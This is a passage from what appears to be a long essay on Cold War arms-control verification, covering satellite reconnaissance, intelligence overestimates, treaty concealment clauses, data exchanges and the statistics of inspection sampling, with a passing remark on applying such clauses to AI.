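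The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, also thought that the estimates were too low. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, allowed outside experts to write assessments that would compete with the annual NIE, a decision that the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* traces to the board's opinion. The best-known group, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as "Team B", and the agencies' own analysts were "Team A".

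Team B's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (CIA, 1976), accused the intelligence agencies of studying Soviet hardware and neglecting what Soviet leaders wanted it for. Team B believed Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect enough superiority within ten years to pursue a much bolder foreign policy. Team A also described a determined build-up, but doubted that Soviet leaders were counting on such superiority within the decade.

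Some of Team B's predictions were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had built about 235. Team B also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one, a claim that no evidence could count against. Garthoff, who reviewed the exercise after most of the records became public, judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B's broader complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapon in isolation. Team B's charge of mirror-imaging was also fair, but that habit had made the 1956 bomber estimate too high, so removing it was no reason to expect a larger threat.

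Team A's side also overestimated Soviet strength. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* cites the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who found that some CIA figures Team B attacked as too low, especially for military spending, were already too high. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its missile forces. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Moscow declared about 6,600 in 1990.

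Podvig also examined the "window of vulnerability", the American fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. He used Soviet records to show that the missiles were much less accurate than the agencies had believed, and that the window had never existed. A photograph of a silo does not show how accurate its missile is, so analysts had to infer accuracy from radio signals during test flights and from assumptions about Soviet engineering.

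### What is indoors or small

Satellite photographs could not show what happened inside buildings. Perry observed in 1977 that the Soviet Union had a great many "light industry buildings", some very large, where it could do almost anything except field-test a weapon. He was concerned about strategic weapons such as missiles, but the Soviet Union was then expanding a biological weapons programme in similar buildings.

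In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that made real vaccines and drugs but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Satellites could photograph its laboratories but not the tanks inside, and a tank that grows anthrax looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production run of several months. It stood beside a factory that made pesticides and other farm products. Moscow could also hold much of the programme as spare production capacity, so it did not need large stockpiles that might reveal the programme.

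In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Satellite pictures of the compound could make a laboratory accident plausible but could not prove one, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet account for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility in 1992. In 1994 *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

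The United States had accused Moscow of violating the treaty well before then, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. They had underestimated a real threat for some fifteen years, and for much of that time they were also overestimating Soviet missiles.

Small or mobile weapons caused similar trouble even in the open. Building a silo means digging up a large area of ground, but a cruise missile requires no such digging. Perry noted that a larger fuel section could double a cruise missile's range with little outward change. A third stage would turn the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Europe, into an ICBM. By 1975 the Soviets could also distinguish Hexagon satellites, which photographed wide areas, from Gambit satellites, which took close-ups. They left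 some equipment out when Hexagon passed and covered or removed it for Gambit. Cloud hid on average 60 percent of the country, and for 60 to 90 days a year neither satellite was in orbit.

### Readers who had already decided

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, most American analysts believed that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical weapons. Iraq had used them in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so the suspicion was reasonable. The analysts' mistake was to treat ambiguous satellite photographs as confirmation.

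On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji, near Baghdad. He said four of its bunkers held chemical munitions, and that a small guard building and a decontamination truck were sure signs of this. He presented a later picture, in which the truck was gone and UN inspectors were arriving, as evidence of a clean-up. The State Department's own intelligence bureau had warned, in reviewing drafts of the speech, that these "decontamination vehicles" were water trucks with legitimate uses. Nine days after the speech Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. By then his teams had found a small number of empty chemical munitions in Iraq, but no chemical weapons.

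A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons in 2005. It found that analysts had relied too heavily on a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. The analysts had also reported increased activity at suspect sites in 2002 without realising that the satellites had started photographing those sites more often. More pictures would show more trucks even if Iraqi traffic had not changed.

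The nuclear case was similar. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that satellite photographs showed Iraq rebuilding facilities at former nuclear sites. There was new construction, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went into the buildings, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no sign of renewed nuclear work there. The UN inspectors did establish one clear violation, which they learned of from Iraq's own declarations rather than from a satellite. A missile had exceeded its permitted range of 150 kilometres in 13 of 40 tests. After the invasion the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible evidence of later production.

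Powell's bunkers and Bush's new buildings were all where they appeared in the photographs. Photographs can usually settle the number, location and size of large objects and, with repeated coverage, how fast builders are adding more. Analysts must infer what an object is for, how well it works, what is inside it and what its owner intends to do next. The first Soviet-American arms agreements dealt mainly with missile launchers and other large objects, and Perry thought that satellites could probably verify those limits. He warned that for later agreements the United States might have to ask again for on-site inspection, which Moscow had refused throughout the negotiations.

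## How each side came to tolerate the other's satellites

Satellites could verify an agreement only if each side tolerated the other's, and in 1960 it was not clear that Moscow would. Soviet forces had just shot down a U-2, whose flight had violated international law because a state controls the airspace above its territory. Governments had not protested, however, when Sputnik and later satellites passed overhead in outer space, and lawyers came to treat that silence as consent, as the American lawyer Soraghan explains in *Reconnaissance Satellites* (1967). But the right to fly over a country did not obviously extend to photographing its missile bases.

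### The campaign against space espionage

Soviet lawyers argued that states could use space only for peaceful purposes, and that military photography was not peaceful. They also argued that a government's secrets were protected wherever the observer was, so spying from orbit was as unlawful as spying from an aircraft. American lawyers replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, and that a satellite could lawfully observe a country just as a ship on the high seas could observe its coast. Soraghan thinks the Americans had the better case, since the Soviet doctrine would have let a government outlaw observation of anything it chose to call secret.

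Khrushchev's more practical objection was that the location of missile bases was useful only to a state that meant to strike first and destroy them. Soraghan answers that the victim of an attack would also need to know where the attacker's remaining missiles were. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Khrushchev, because the photographs that disproved the missile gap also showed American planners where to aim when the United States had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

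The Soviet Union proposed a ban on reconnaissance satellites in a draft declaration on space law, which it submitted to a United Nations subcommittee on 6 June 1962 (date from the Russian lawyer Kolosov, 1997). It tried again in April 1963. *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a newspaper report from that month (Papers Past), summarised the clause as holding that collecting intelligence by satellite was incompatible with humanity's objectives in space.

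Washington had expected this. In May 1962 President Kennedy used *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962) to order a review of every negotiation that touched on satellite reconnaissance, and in July he approved a policy that lasted for years. The National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence was secret, ran the American spy satellites. Its internal paper *The National Reconnaissance Program*, from the end of the decade, lists the policy's main points. American officials would defend the legality of observation if challenged, but would avoid the words "reconnaissance satellites" in public. They would not say which military launches carried cameras, and they would refuse any agreement that required them to declare each satellite's purpose or allow inspection before launch.

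The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, written while officials were preparing this policy, argued that if the United States boasted about its satellites, Soviet leaders would feel obliged to react for the sake of prestige. The drafters expected that Moscow might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963. They doubted that they could prevent an attempt, but hoped to make it more politically damaging for Moscow. They wanted officials to brief allies discreetly, usually one government at a time, and to leave no documents behind.

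The Soviet protests stopped in the autumn of 1963. The last one Soraghan found is an article the jurist Korovin published that September. In December the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on space law that, according to Kolosov, included most of the Soviet draft. The declaration did not mention reconnaissance.

The Soviet Union's own satellites probably had much to do with its tolerance of American ones. The first successful Soviet photographic satellite, a Zenit, flew in April 1962. In the summer of 1963 Khrushchev told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that the Soviets were photographing the United States, and offered to show him some pictures. That July the CIA's director told the secretary of state that the agency already had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite images. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) calls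 the remark puzzling, because nobody had known that the CIA could obtain such images.

But owning a satellite can't fully explain why Moscow came to tolerate American ones, because Soviet lawyers kept protesting for more than a year after the first Zenit flight. In *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a memorandum the CIA later released, Alexis Johnson of the State Department said Moscow was prepared "for the moment" to live with American satellites, partly because it had no feasible way to stop them. By the end of the decade, the National Reconnaissance Office was describing a "gradual tacit acceptance" of satellite overflight and warning that open discussion could destroy it.

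### Negotiating about secret satellites

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Both delegations knew they would have to rely mostly on satellites to check compliance, but neither government officially acknowledged having spy satellites. They used the phrase "national technical means", which covers the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check compliance without entering the other's territory. *The Faces of Verification*, another 1977 paper by Perry, traces the phrase to nuclear test ban talks in 1961 and credits the Soviets with the word "technical".

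Some American agencies had wanted to be more open about the satellites. In 1968 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which prepared the American negotiating positions, proposed declassifying the satellites' existence and telling the Soviets about them. The intelligence agencies objected that the disclosure would be irreversible, and the government told its delegates to refer only to "national means of verification". In May 1969, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, NASA suggested a separate, open satellite used only to verify the treaty. The government rejected that too.

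Secrecy made it harder to reassure Congress and voters that the United States could catch Soviet cheating, because officials could not tell them how. The satellites were already partly public knowledge, since President Johnson had talked about them to an audience in Nashville in March 1967 and newspapers had reported it. But the American government did not officially acknowledge them until October 1978, when President Carter mentioned them in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. Until then, as Richelson (2007) shows in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, officials had blocked nearly every proposal for more openness, usually arguing that the risks of change outweighed the benefits.

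The satellites also limited what a treaty could ban. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These missiles release multiple objects in space, but so did American spy satellites when they dropped their film capsules, and the new Hexagon would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office looked for an observable difference between the two, such as weight, drag or the time of release. He reported that none was distinctive enough to make a ban verifiable. The 1972 agreements did not restrict multiple warheads, and the difficulty of telling them from film capsules was only one of several reasons.

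### What the clauses of 1972 left open

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two missile-defence sites, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement protect observation in almost identical words.

Each party was to use the national technical means "at its disposal" to verify compliance, in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither text lists the means. In 1970 Soviet negotiators had said informally that they distinguished national means from espionage, and gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. The American delegation did not press them on whether they objected to the aircraft or to the detail in its photographs, and Perry points out that nobody established which it was. If it was the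 detail, Moscow could later have called a satellite with a good enough camera espionage too.

Washington planned to state for the record that the clause required no change in how either side used its national means. The Soviet delegation at first agreed to stay silent, but in February 1972 it said it would reply that the article was adequate without any statement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred to make no formal statement. The agreed statements published with the treaties contain no such sentence.

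The next paragraph forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means. It does not define interference. Destroying a satellite would plainly count, but the text does not mention dazzling its camera with a laser. Nor does the paragraph stop either side from building an anti-satellite weapon and testing it on a target of its own. It protects only means that operate as the previous paragraph requires, so a government looking for an excuse could dispute whether a particular satellite qualified.

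The parties also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. They remained free to hide anything the agreements did not limit. A government that complained had to show that the other side had hidden something on purpose and that this impeded verification. To show that it impeded verification, the government might have to reveal what its satellites could normally see.

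This last promise exempted each side's "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The exception mattered most for submarines, which shipyards could work on under cover. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it attached particular importance to the concealment rules where submarines were being fitted out or berthed. But neither agreement recorded what current practices were in 1972, so each side could later argue that a particular roof or net was an existing practice. Perry reports that by 1977 Americans thought the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of this gap. A similar clause for AI would also have to close it.

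### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints. It met in private in Geneva, normally twice a year. It had no inspectors and could not rule on who was right. Each side described what it had seen and asked the other for an explanation. In 1978, the Carter administration gave the Senate an account of the early cases.

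| Complaint | Reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1973: extra Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design | They were launch-control posts | The US came to agree and closed the case in 1977 |
| US, 1974: Soviet concealment was growing | Moscow denied a violation | By early 1975 the growth had stopped |
| US, 1975: an air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles | It was there for range safety and measurement | The activity stopped soon afterwards |
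| USSR, from 1973: shelters over American missile silos | They kept bad weather off the work | The US made them about half as large in 1977 |

The silo case bears most directly on threat inflation. American satellite photographs correctly showed new holes at Soviet missile fields, and a cautious analyst might well have counted them as launchers. In the 1950s he would have had nobody to ask, but now the Soviets had given an answer that later intelligence could check, and it turned out to be true.

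The commission also settled some definitions, including, in 1978, what counted as testing a radar for missile defence. It could do little where the parties had never agreed on a rule. In 1972 the Soviets had refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own definition, and Moscow then deployed a missile that many in Washington thought too large. Perry quotes a 1975 exchange in which a senator asked Defence Secretary James Schlesinger whether changes to Soviet ICBMs were a clear violation. Schlesinger replied that they violated an American interpretation of an American statement, and he doubted that this bound the Soviets.

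### Encrypted test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements called telemetry to its engineers, such as its acceleration and how its engines are burning. American satellites, ships and ground stations intercepted Soviet telemetry, and analysts used it to work out how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it could release. American officials discussed a ban on disguising telemetry in 1969, according to The Space Review, but the 1972 agreements do not mention it. Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of their signals in the 1970s. American concern grew in 1979, when the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of two listening posts that had tracked Soviet launches.

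The SALT II treaty, signed that June, set a compromise: each side could encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The rule was hard to enforce because, to prove a violation, Washington would have had to say which measurements it needed, revealing which ones it could intercept and which it could do without. Soviet officials invited Washington to name the measurements, and it refused. In the 1980s the Soviets encrypted nearly all the telemetry from a new mobile missile, the SS-25. The Reagan administration called this a violation, although the Senate had never approved the treaty, and Moscow denied the charge.

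The two governments ended the dispute with a simpler rule in the START treaty of 1991, which banned encryption of missile telemetry, with narrow exceptions, and required each side to give the other recordings of its test flights. Neither side had to prove any longer that a particular coded signal mattered. By then Moscow was ready to share a great deal of information about its forces, including detailed declarations.

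### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning. The 1972 treaty restricted such radars because a nationwide missile defence would need them and they take years to build. It required any new ones built to warn of missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. This one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

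The treaty exempted radars that track objects in space, however, and Moscow said this was one of them, so analysts again had to work out what a building was for. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the American answer. The radar's face pointed towards the horizon, where a missile would first appear, and would rarely have a useful view of satellites. The radar also resembled others that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars, and it filled a large gap in their warning network. This was inference, but it was stronger than the reasoning about Semipalatinsk because analysts could compare the radar with known examples.

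In September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen visit the site, with aides and a journalist. They spent about four hours there and took hundreds of photographs. They found unfinished buildings, poor workmanship and no working electronics. They saw no sign that the builders had strengthened the structure to survive a nuclear attack, which one might expect of a radar meant to direct a missile defence, and they thought that role unlikely. The administration still maintained that the radar was illegal. The visit had little bearing on that charge, which depended mainly on where the radar stood and which way it faced.

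The Soviets then slowed the construction, but Washington rejected even a complete halt as inadequate. In 1988 it instructed the American delegates to demand that Moscow demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations, and to warn that the United States might otherwise declare a material breach of the treaty. They were also to refuse any trade for the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Moscow considered those illegal as well, and had an arguable case, because the United States was installing modern phased-array radars outside its own territory. Washington said it was only modernising radars that the treaty already permitted.

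Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. Later Soviet accounts say that it was an early-warning radar and that planners put it inland because building on the frozen ground further north would have cost much more.

The Americans had been right about the violation and about what the radar was. But the 1988 instructions also said that the violation and other Soviet activities together suggested Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles, and no such defence appeared. Although the satellites had found a building the size of a small stadium, it took six years, a visit and a new Soviet leadership to get an admission.

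### Why tolerance lasted, and where it was weak

By the mid-1960s both sides had satellites, so a government that attacked the other's could expect to lose its own soon afterwards. This is the usual explanation for why the tolerance lasted, and it is probably right but incomplete, because the two sides would not have lost equally. Washington depended on satellites for most of what it knew about Soviet forces, while Moscow could learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. If mutual loss had been the only restraint, the Soviets should have been more tempted to interfere.

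The Soviets also held back because they wanted a treaty limiting American weapons, including missile defences. No American government could sign an agreement it couldn't verify, and since the Soviets refused on-site inspection, they had to accept satellites to get a treaty. The Space Review reports that toward the end of 1970, Soviet negotiators also showed that they wanted protection for their own satellites.

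Anti-satellite weapons were the greatest threat to this tolerance. The Soviet Union tested one in orbit in October 1970, during the talks. French newspapers soon reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite, though the National Reconnaissance Office had no sign of it. In 1975 intense infrared light from Soviet territory struck American warning satellites, and some people suspected a laser attack. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. Such a false alarm could have done damage during a crisis, because when a satellite stops working, its operators cannot tell from the satellite whether it was attacked or broke down.

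The Soviets paused their tests of anti-satellite weapons after 1971 and resumed them in 1976. The United States kept nuclear-armed missiles in the Pacific for use against satellites until the mid-1970s, and in 1985 an American fighter destroyed an old American satellite with a missile. The two governments discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979 but did not agree on one. There is no public evidence that either ever attacked the other's satellites.

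The legal protection has since weakened. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, listed the later treaties that repeated the promise of non-interference, and warned around 2010 that the promise would lapse when those treaties did. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, the last limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The main surviving promise between the two countries may now be in a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which renews automatically every five years unless one of them gives notice.

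## How treaty data exchanges worked

The American and Soviet governments could count each other's missile silos in satellite images, but they had to infer most other details of each other's forces. In the late 1970s they began to share some of this information. In a data exchange, each party to a treaty declares, on a schedule, the numbers, types and locations of its weapons that the treaty covers. By 2011 American and Russian officials were exchanging data twice a year, including the number of warheads on individual missiles, and then visiting each other's bases to check it.

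### From the list to the visit

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its data annex, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, gives coordinates for each missile base to the second of latitude, or within about 30 metres on the ground. At Postavy, in what is now Belarus, the Soviets declared nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters and nine fixed shelters for the launchers. The parties also listed bases that had no missiles, such as Woensdrecht, a Dutch base meant for American cruise missiles, so any missile seen there later would have contradicted the list.

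Later treaties added serial numbers. START, signed in 1991, required one for each mobile ICBM, and New START, signed in 2010, required one for every long-range missile and heavy bomber. A party therefore can't show inspectors the same missile at two bases as if it were two, or substitute another missile for one it has reported destroyed.

A list of weapons goes out of date when someone moves a missile, so the parties to New START notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed an item. They had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications by early 2023. They also updated the whole database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

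In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit the other's facility and compare what is there with the list. In a New START "Type One" inspection, a team went at short notice to a base with deployed weapons and picked one missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

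The INF Treaty also made it easier for each side's satellites to observe the other's missile launchers. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for mobile ICBMs and leave the launchers in the open for 12 hours. The other side had six hours to comply, which left little time to bring in launchers from elsewhere.

If the list and the evidence disagreed, a party could take the matter to a joint commission. Each of the later treaties had one, and like the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972, it could not rule on who was right. But the lists allowed much narrower complaints. An American delegate could ask why a base listed as having nine launchers had ten, instead of having to ask what a hole in the ground was for.

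### What makes a declaration worth having

Khrushchev risked nothing when he announced the mass production of ICBMs in 1959, because nobody could check the claim and he had not said where the missiles were. A photograph is better evidence than such a claim, but analysts must still decide what it shows and estimate how many other objects they have missed.

A detailed declaration lists what the other side should find at each place. Any photograph, intercepted message, defector or inspector can then contradict it. A government that lies has to keep the lie consistent with all of these for years without knowing which the other side has. It must also decide where to put any undeclared weapons. An inspector may count them at a declared base, and a single clear photograph of one anywhere else is evidence of a violation.

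The declaration is also useful to an honest government. In the 1950s, Moscow could not have credibly shown that it had few bombers, even if it had wanted to. Under New START, a party that declared three warheads on a missile could let the other side choose that missile and check the number.

Data exchanges work only if each side can check the other's data. Without satellites or inspectors, the same list would be worth little more than Khrushchev's speech. Exchanging lists is also risky, because exact coordinates for missile bases would help the other side target them.

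### Forty years of growing disclosure

In the SALT I talks, the Soviet delegation gave no figures for Soviet forces, so both sides worked from American figures. John Newhouse, who wrote an early history of the talks, reports that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet forces in front of the civilians on his delegation. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of Soviet ICBM launchers without stating it, so American officials had to give Congress their own estimate of 1,618.

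SALT II, signed in 1979, included an agreed data base. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. American intelligence already knew most of this, and the declaration didn't list bases, but the totals were now official Soviet figures. According to a well-known story, when the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov handed them over, he said the Americans had just repealed 400 years of Russian history.

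SALT II also limited missiles with several warheads, but satellites could not distinguish these from single-warhead missiles in their silos. The negotiators therefore agreed on a counting rule, which is a way to convert something observable into a number that a treaty limits. If a party had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule could overstate how many such missiles a side had, but each side could apply it without inspecting the other's missiles.

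The INF Treaty introduced the inspections that Washington had been proposing for more than 30 years. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) calls the distance the Soviets moved on verification unprecedented and gives much of the credit for the treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military. Once Moscow accepted intrusive inspection, Washington became reluctant to let Soviet officers into American factories and dropped its own demand for inspections anywhere at any time.

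*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) describes how, from 1 July 1988, American teams of ten had 60 days to visit 130 Soviet sites and compare them with the declaration, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Together, the two sides could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first year. Each could also keep up to 30 people permanently outside one factory. The Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling a similar-looking ICBM. The Pentagon set up a new agency for the work and initially planned for up to 400 staff and a budget of more than $120 million a year.

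START applied the same methods to long-range weapons, but it still attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads however many it carried. START lapsed in December 2009, and inspections stopped until New START took effect on 5 February 2011.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the parties counted the warheads actually on board each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead. The bomber figure was a compromise. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero, but an American B-52 can carry up to 20.

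The parties had seven years to reach the limits, and both met them by February 2018. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two. Type Two inspections covered sites with only non-deployed weapons. START had allowed 28 short-notice inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the reduction was smaller than it appears, because one Type One visit did the work of two visits under START, and Russia had far fewer sites by then.

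### What a sample can catch

Inspectors could visit only a fraction of what the other side had declared. Suppose a party lists 100 items, 10 of them falsely, and inspectors pick 18 at random. The chance that the first pick is a correctly listed item is 90 in 100. If it is, 89 of the remaining 99 items are correctly listed, so the chance for the second pick is 89 in 99, and so on down to 73 in 83 for the eighteenth. Multiplying these gives about a 12 percent chance of missing every false entry, and so about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

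In general, if N is the number of declared items, k the number of false ones and n the number inspected, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

With one false entry, the chance is only 18 percent. The last column below uses ten inspections because New START allowed at most ten Type One visits a year, and inspectors could open one missile per visit.

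| False entries among 100 | 18 inspected | 10 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% |
| 5 | 64% | 42% |
| 10 | 88% | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% |

Sampling will therefore probably catch large-scale cheating but miss a small violation. This was acceptable for nuclear warheads, since one extra warhead among 1,550 makes little difference. Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection. If a party left a single false entry uncorrected and inspectors made 18 fresh random picks every year, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding it within five years.

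The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random, and that the hosts can't guess their choice or correct the item before they arrive. Inspectors who use satellite photographs to choose may do better. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they see. If they recognised only half, the 88 percent would fall to about 62 percent.

Above all, the formula assumes that any cheating happens at declared sites. In October 1989 the Soviets declared that they had destroyed all their SS-23 missiles, as the INF Treaty required. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990) recounts that in March 1990 East Germany announced it was destroying some of its combat-ready SS-23s, and that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty and no longer owned them. Whether or not that was honest, inspectors could not have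 found these missiles by visiting declared Soviet sites.

### The SS-20 count

In November 1987, the Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, called the figure "absurdly low", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. At a Senate hearing in January 1988, Helms said that classified DIA data allowed for up to 300 more, and he asked why the CIA and the State Department accepted the Soviet number when the DIA did not (Belcher, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, *Washington Times*, 1988).

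The agencies could check the number of launchers much better than the number of missiles. In early 1987 the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* put the number of operational SS-20 launchers at 441. The Soviet declaration listed 48 SS-20 bases with a total of 405 launchers, and another 124 launchers for intermediate-range missiles as not deployed. The difference of 36 could easily be launchers the Soviets had withdrawn from service. Missiles were harder to count because crews could reload an SS-20 launcher and the spare missiles were indoors. Analysts had to infer the number of spares, presumably from production and storage space, much as they had once inferred the number of bombers from factory floor area.

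Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, answered that the Soviet data mostly fell within the range of estimates. He conceded that no inspection system could rule out hidden Soviet missiles. But he said the Soviets could not test-fire a hidden force, so they would trust it less every year.

In May 1991, with American inspectors watching, the Soviets destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s, four more than they had declared in 1987. A government hiding another 300 missiles would also have destroyed the ones it had declared, so this does not prove the DIA wrong. But no hidden stock has been found, even though the Soviet Union broke up that December and many of the bases were then in independent Belarus and Ukraine. The 1987 count of 650 was probably honest, with the difference of four due to a small error or a later correction. After 1991 the size of the original stock hardly mattered,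 because even one surviving Soviet SS-20 would have violated the treaty.

### Troop numbers in Vienna

Publishing figures achieved much less at the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, which opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were trying to agree on cuts to their troops in central Europe. In 1976 the Pact reported having about 805,000 ground troops and 182,000 air force personnel there. The reference article *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* gives the Western estimates as 956,000 and 224,000.

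The Eastern and Western counts of Pact ground troops differed by about 150,000, enough to determine whether the Pact would have to make much larger cuts than NATO. NATO had just under 800,000 ground troops in the area, so by the Eastern count the two sides were nearly level and could make similar cuts. By the Western count, the Pact would have to withdraw far more troops than NATO to reach an equal ceiling.

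The Western estimate was also uncertain. In July 1973, according to the State Department's documentary history *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, two White House officials warned Henry Kissinger that the data were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops in the area than it had previously reported. The allies also disagreed. According to an instruction in the CIA's files, American delegates were to enter a formal reservation if a NATO conference voted for totals materially higher than those it had agreed on in June.

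The East had its own reasons to prefer low numbers. Drawing on newly opened archives, Bluth finds that the East wanted to keep its military advantages while limiting West German forces.

Nobody could settle the argument over troop numbers from outside, because a satellite can't count the men in a barracks. The two sides also disagreed about which uniformed men counted as soldiers, and the Warsaw Pact gave totals without a list of units that anyone could visit. In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on figures before the first cuts and asked instead for 30 inspections a year, but they still didn't reach an agreement.

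In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published much fuller figures for the whole of Europe. It claimed rough parity with NATO but admitted to having nearly twice as many tanks. The Soviet foreign minister had just warned that figures should not become "an obstacle to politics", the Los Angeles Times reported in *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The Vienna talks ended a few days later without a treaty, after more than 15 years. The 1990 agreement on conventional forces limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which inspectors could count, and required each country to declare them unit by unit.

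### The end of New START

In March 2020 the United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Moscow refused, saying that travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The data exchanges continued for a while. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

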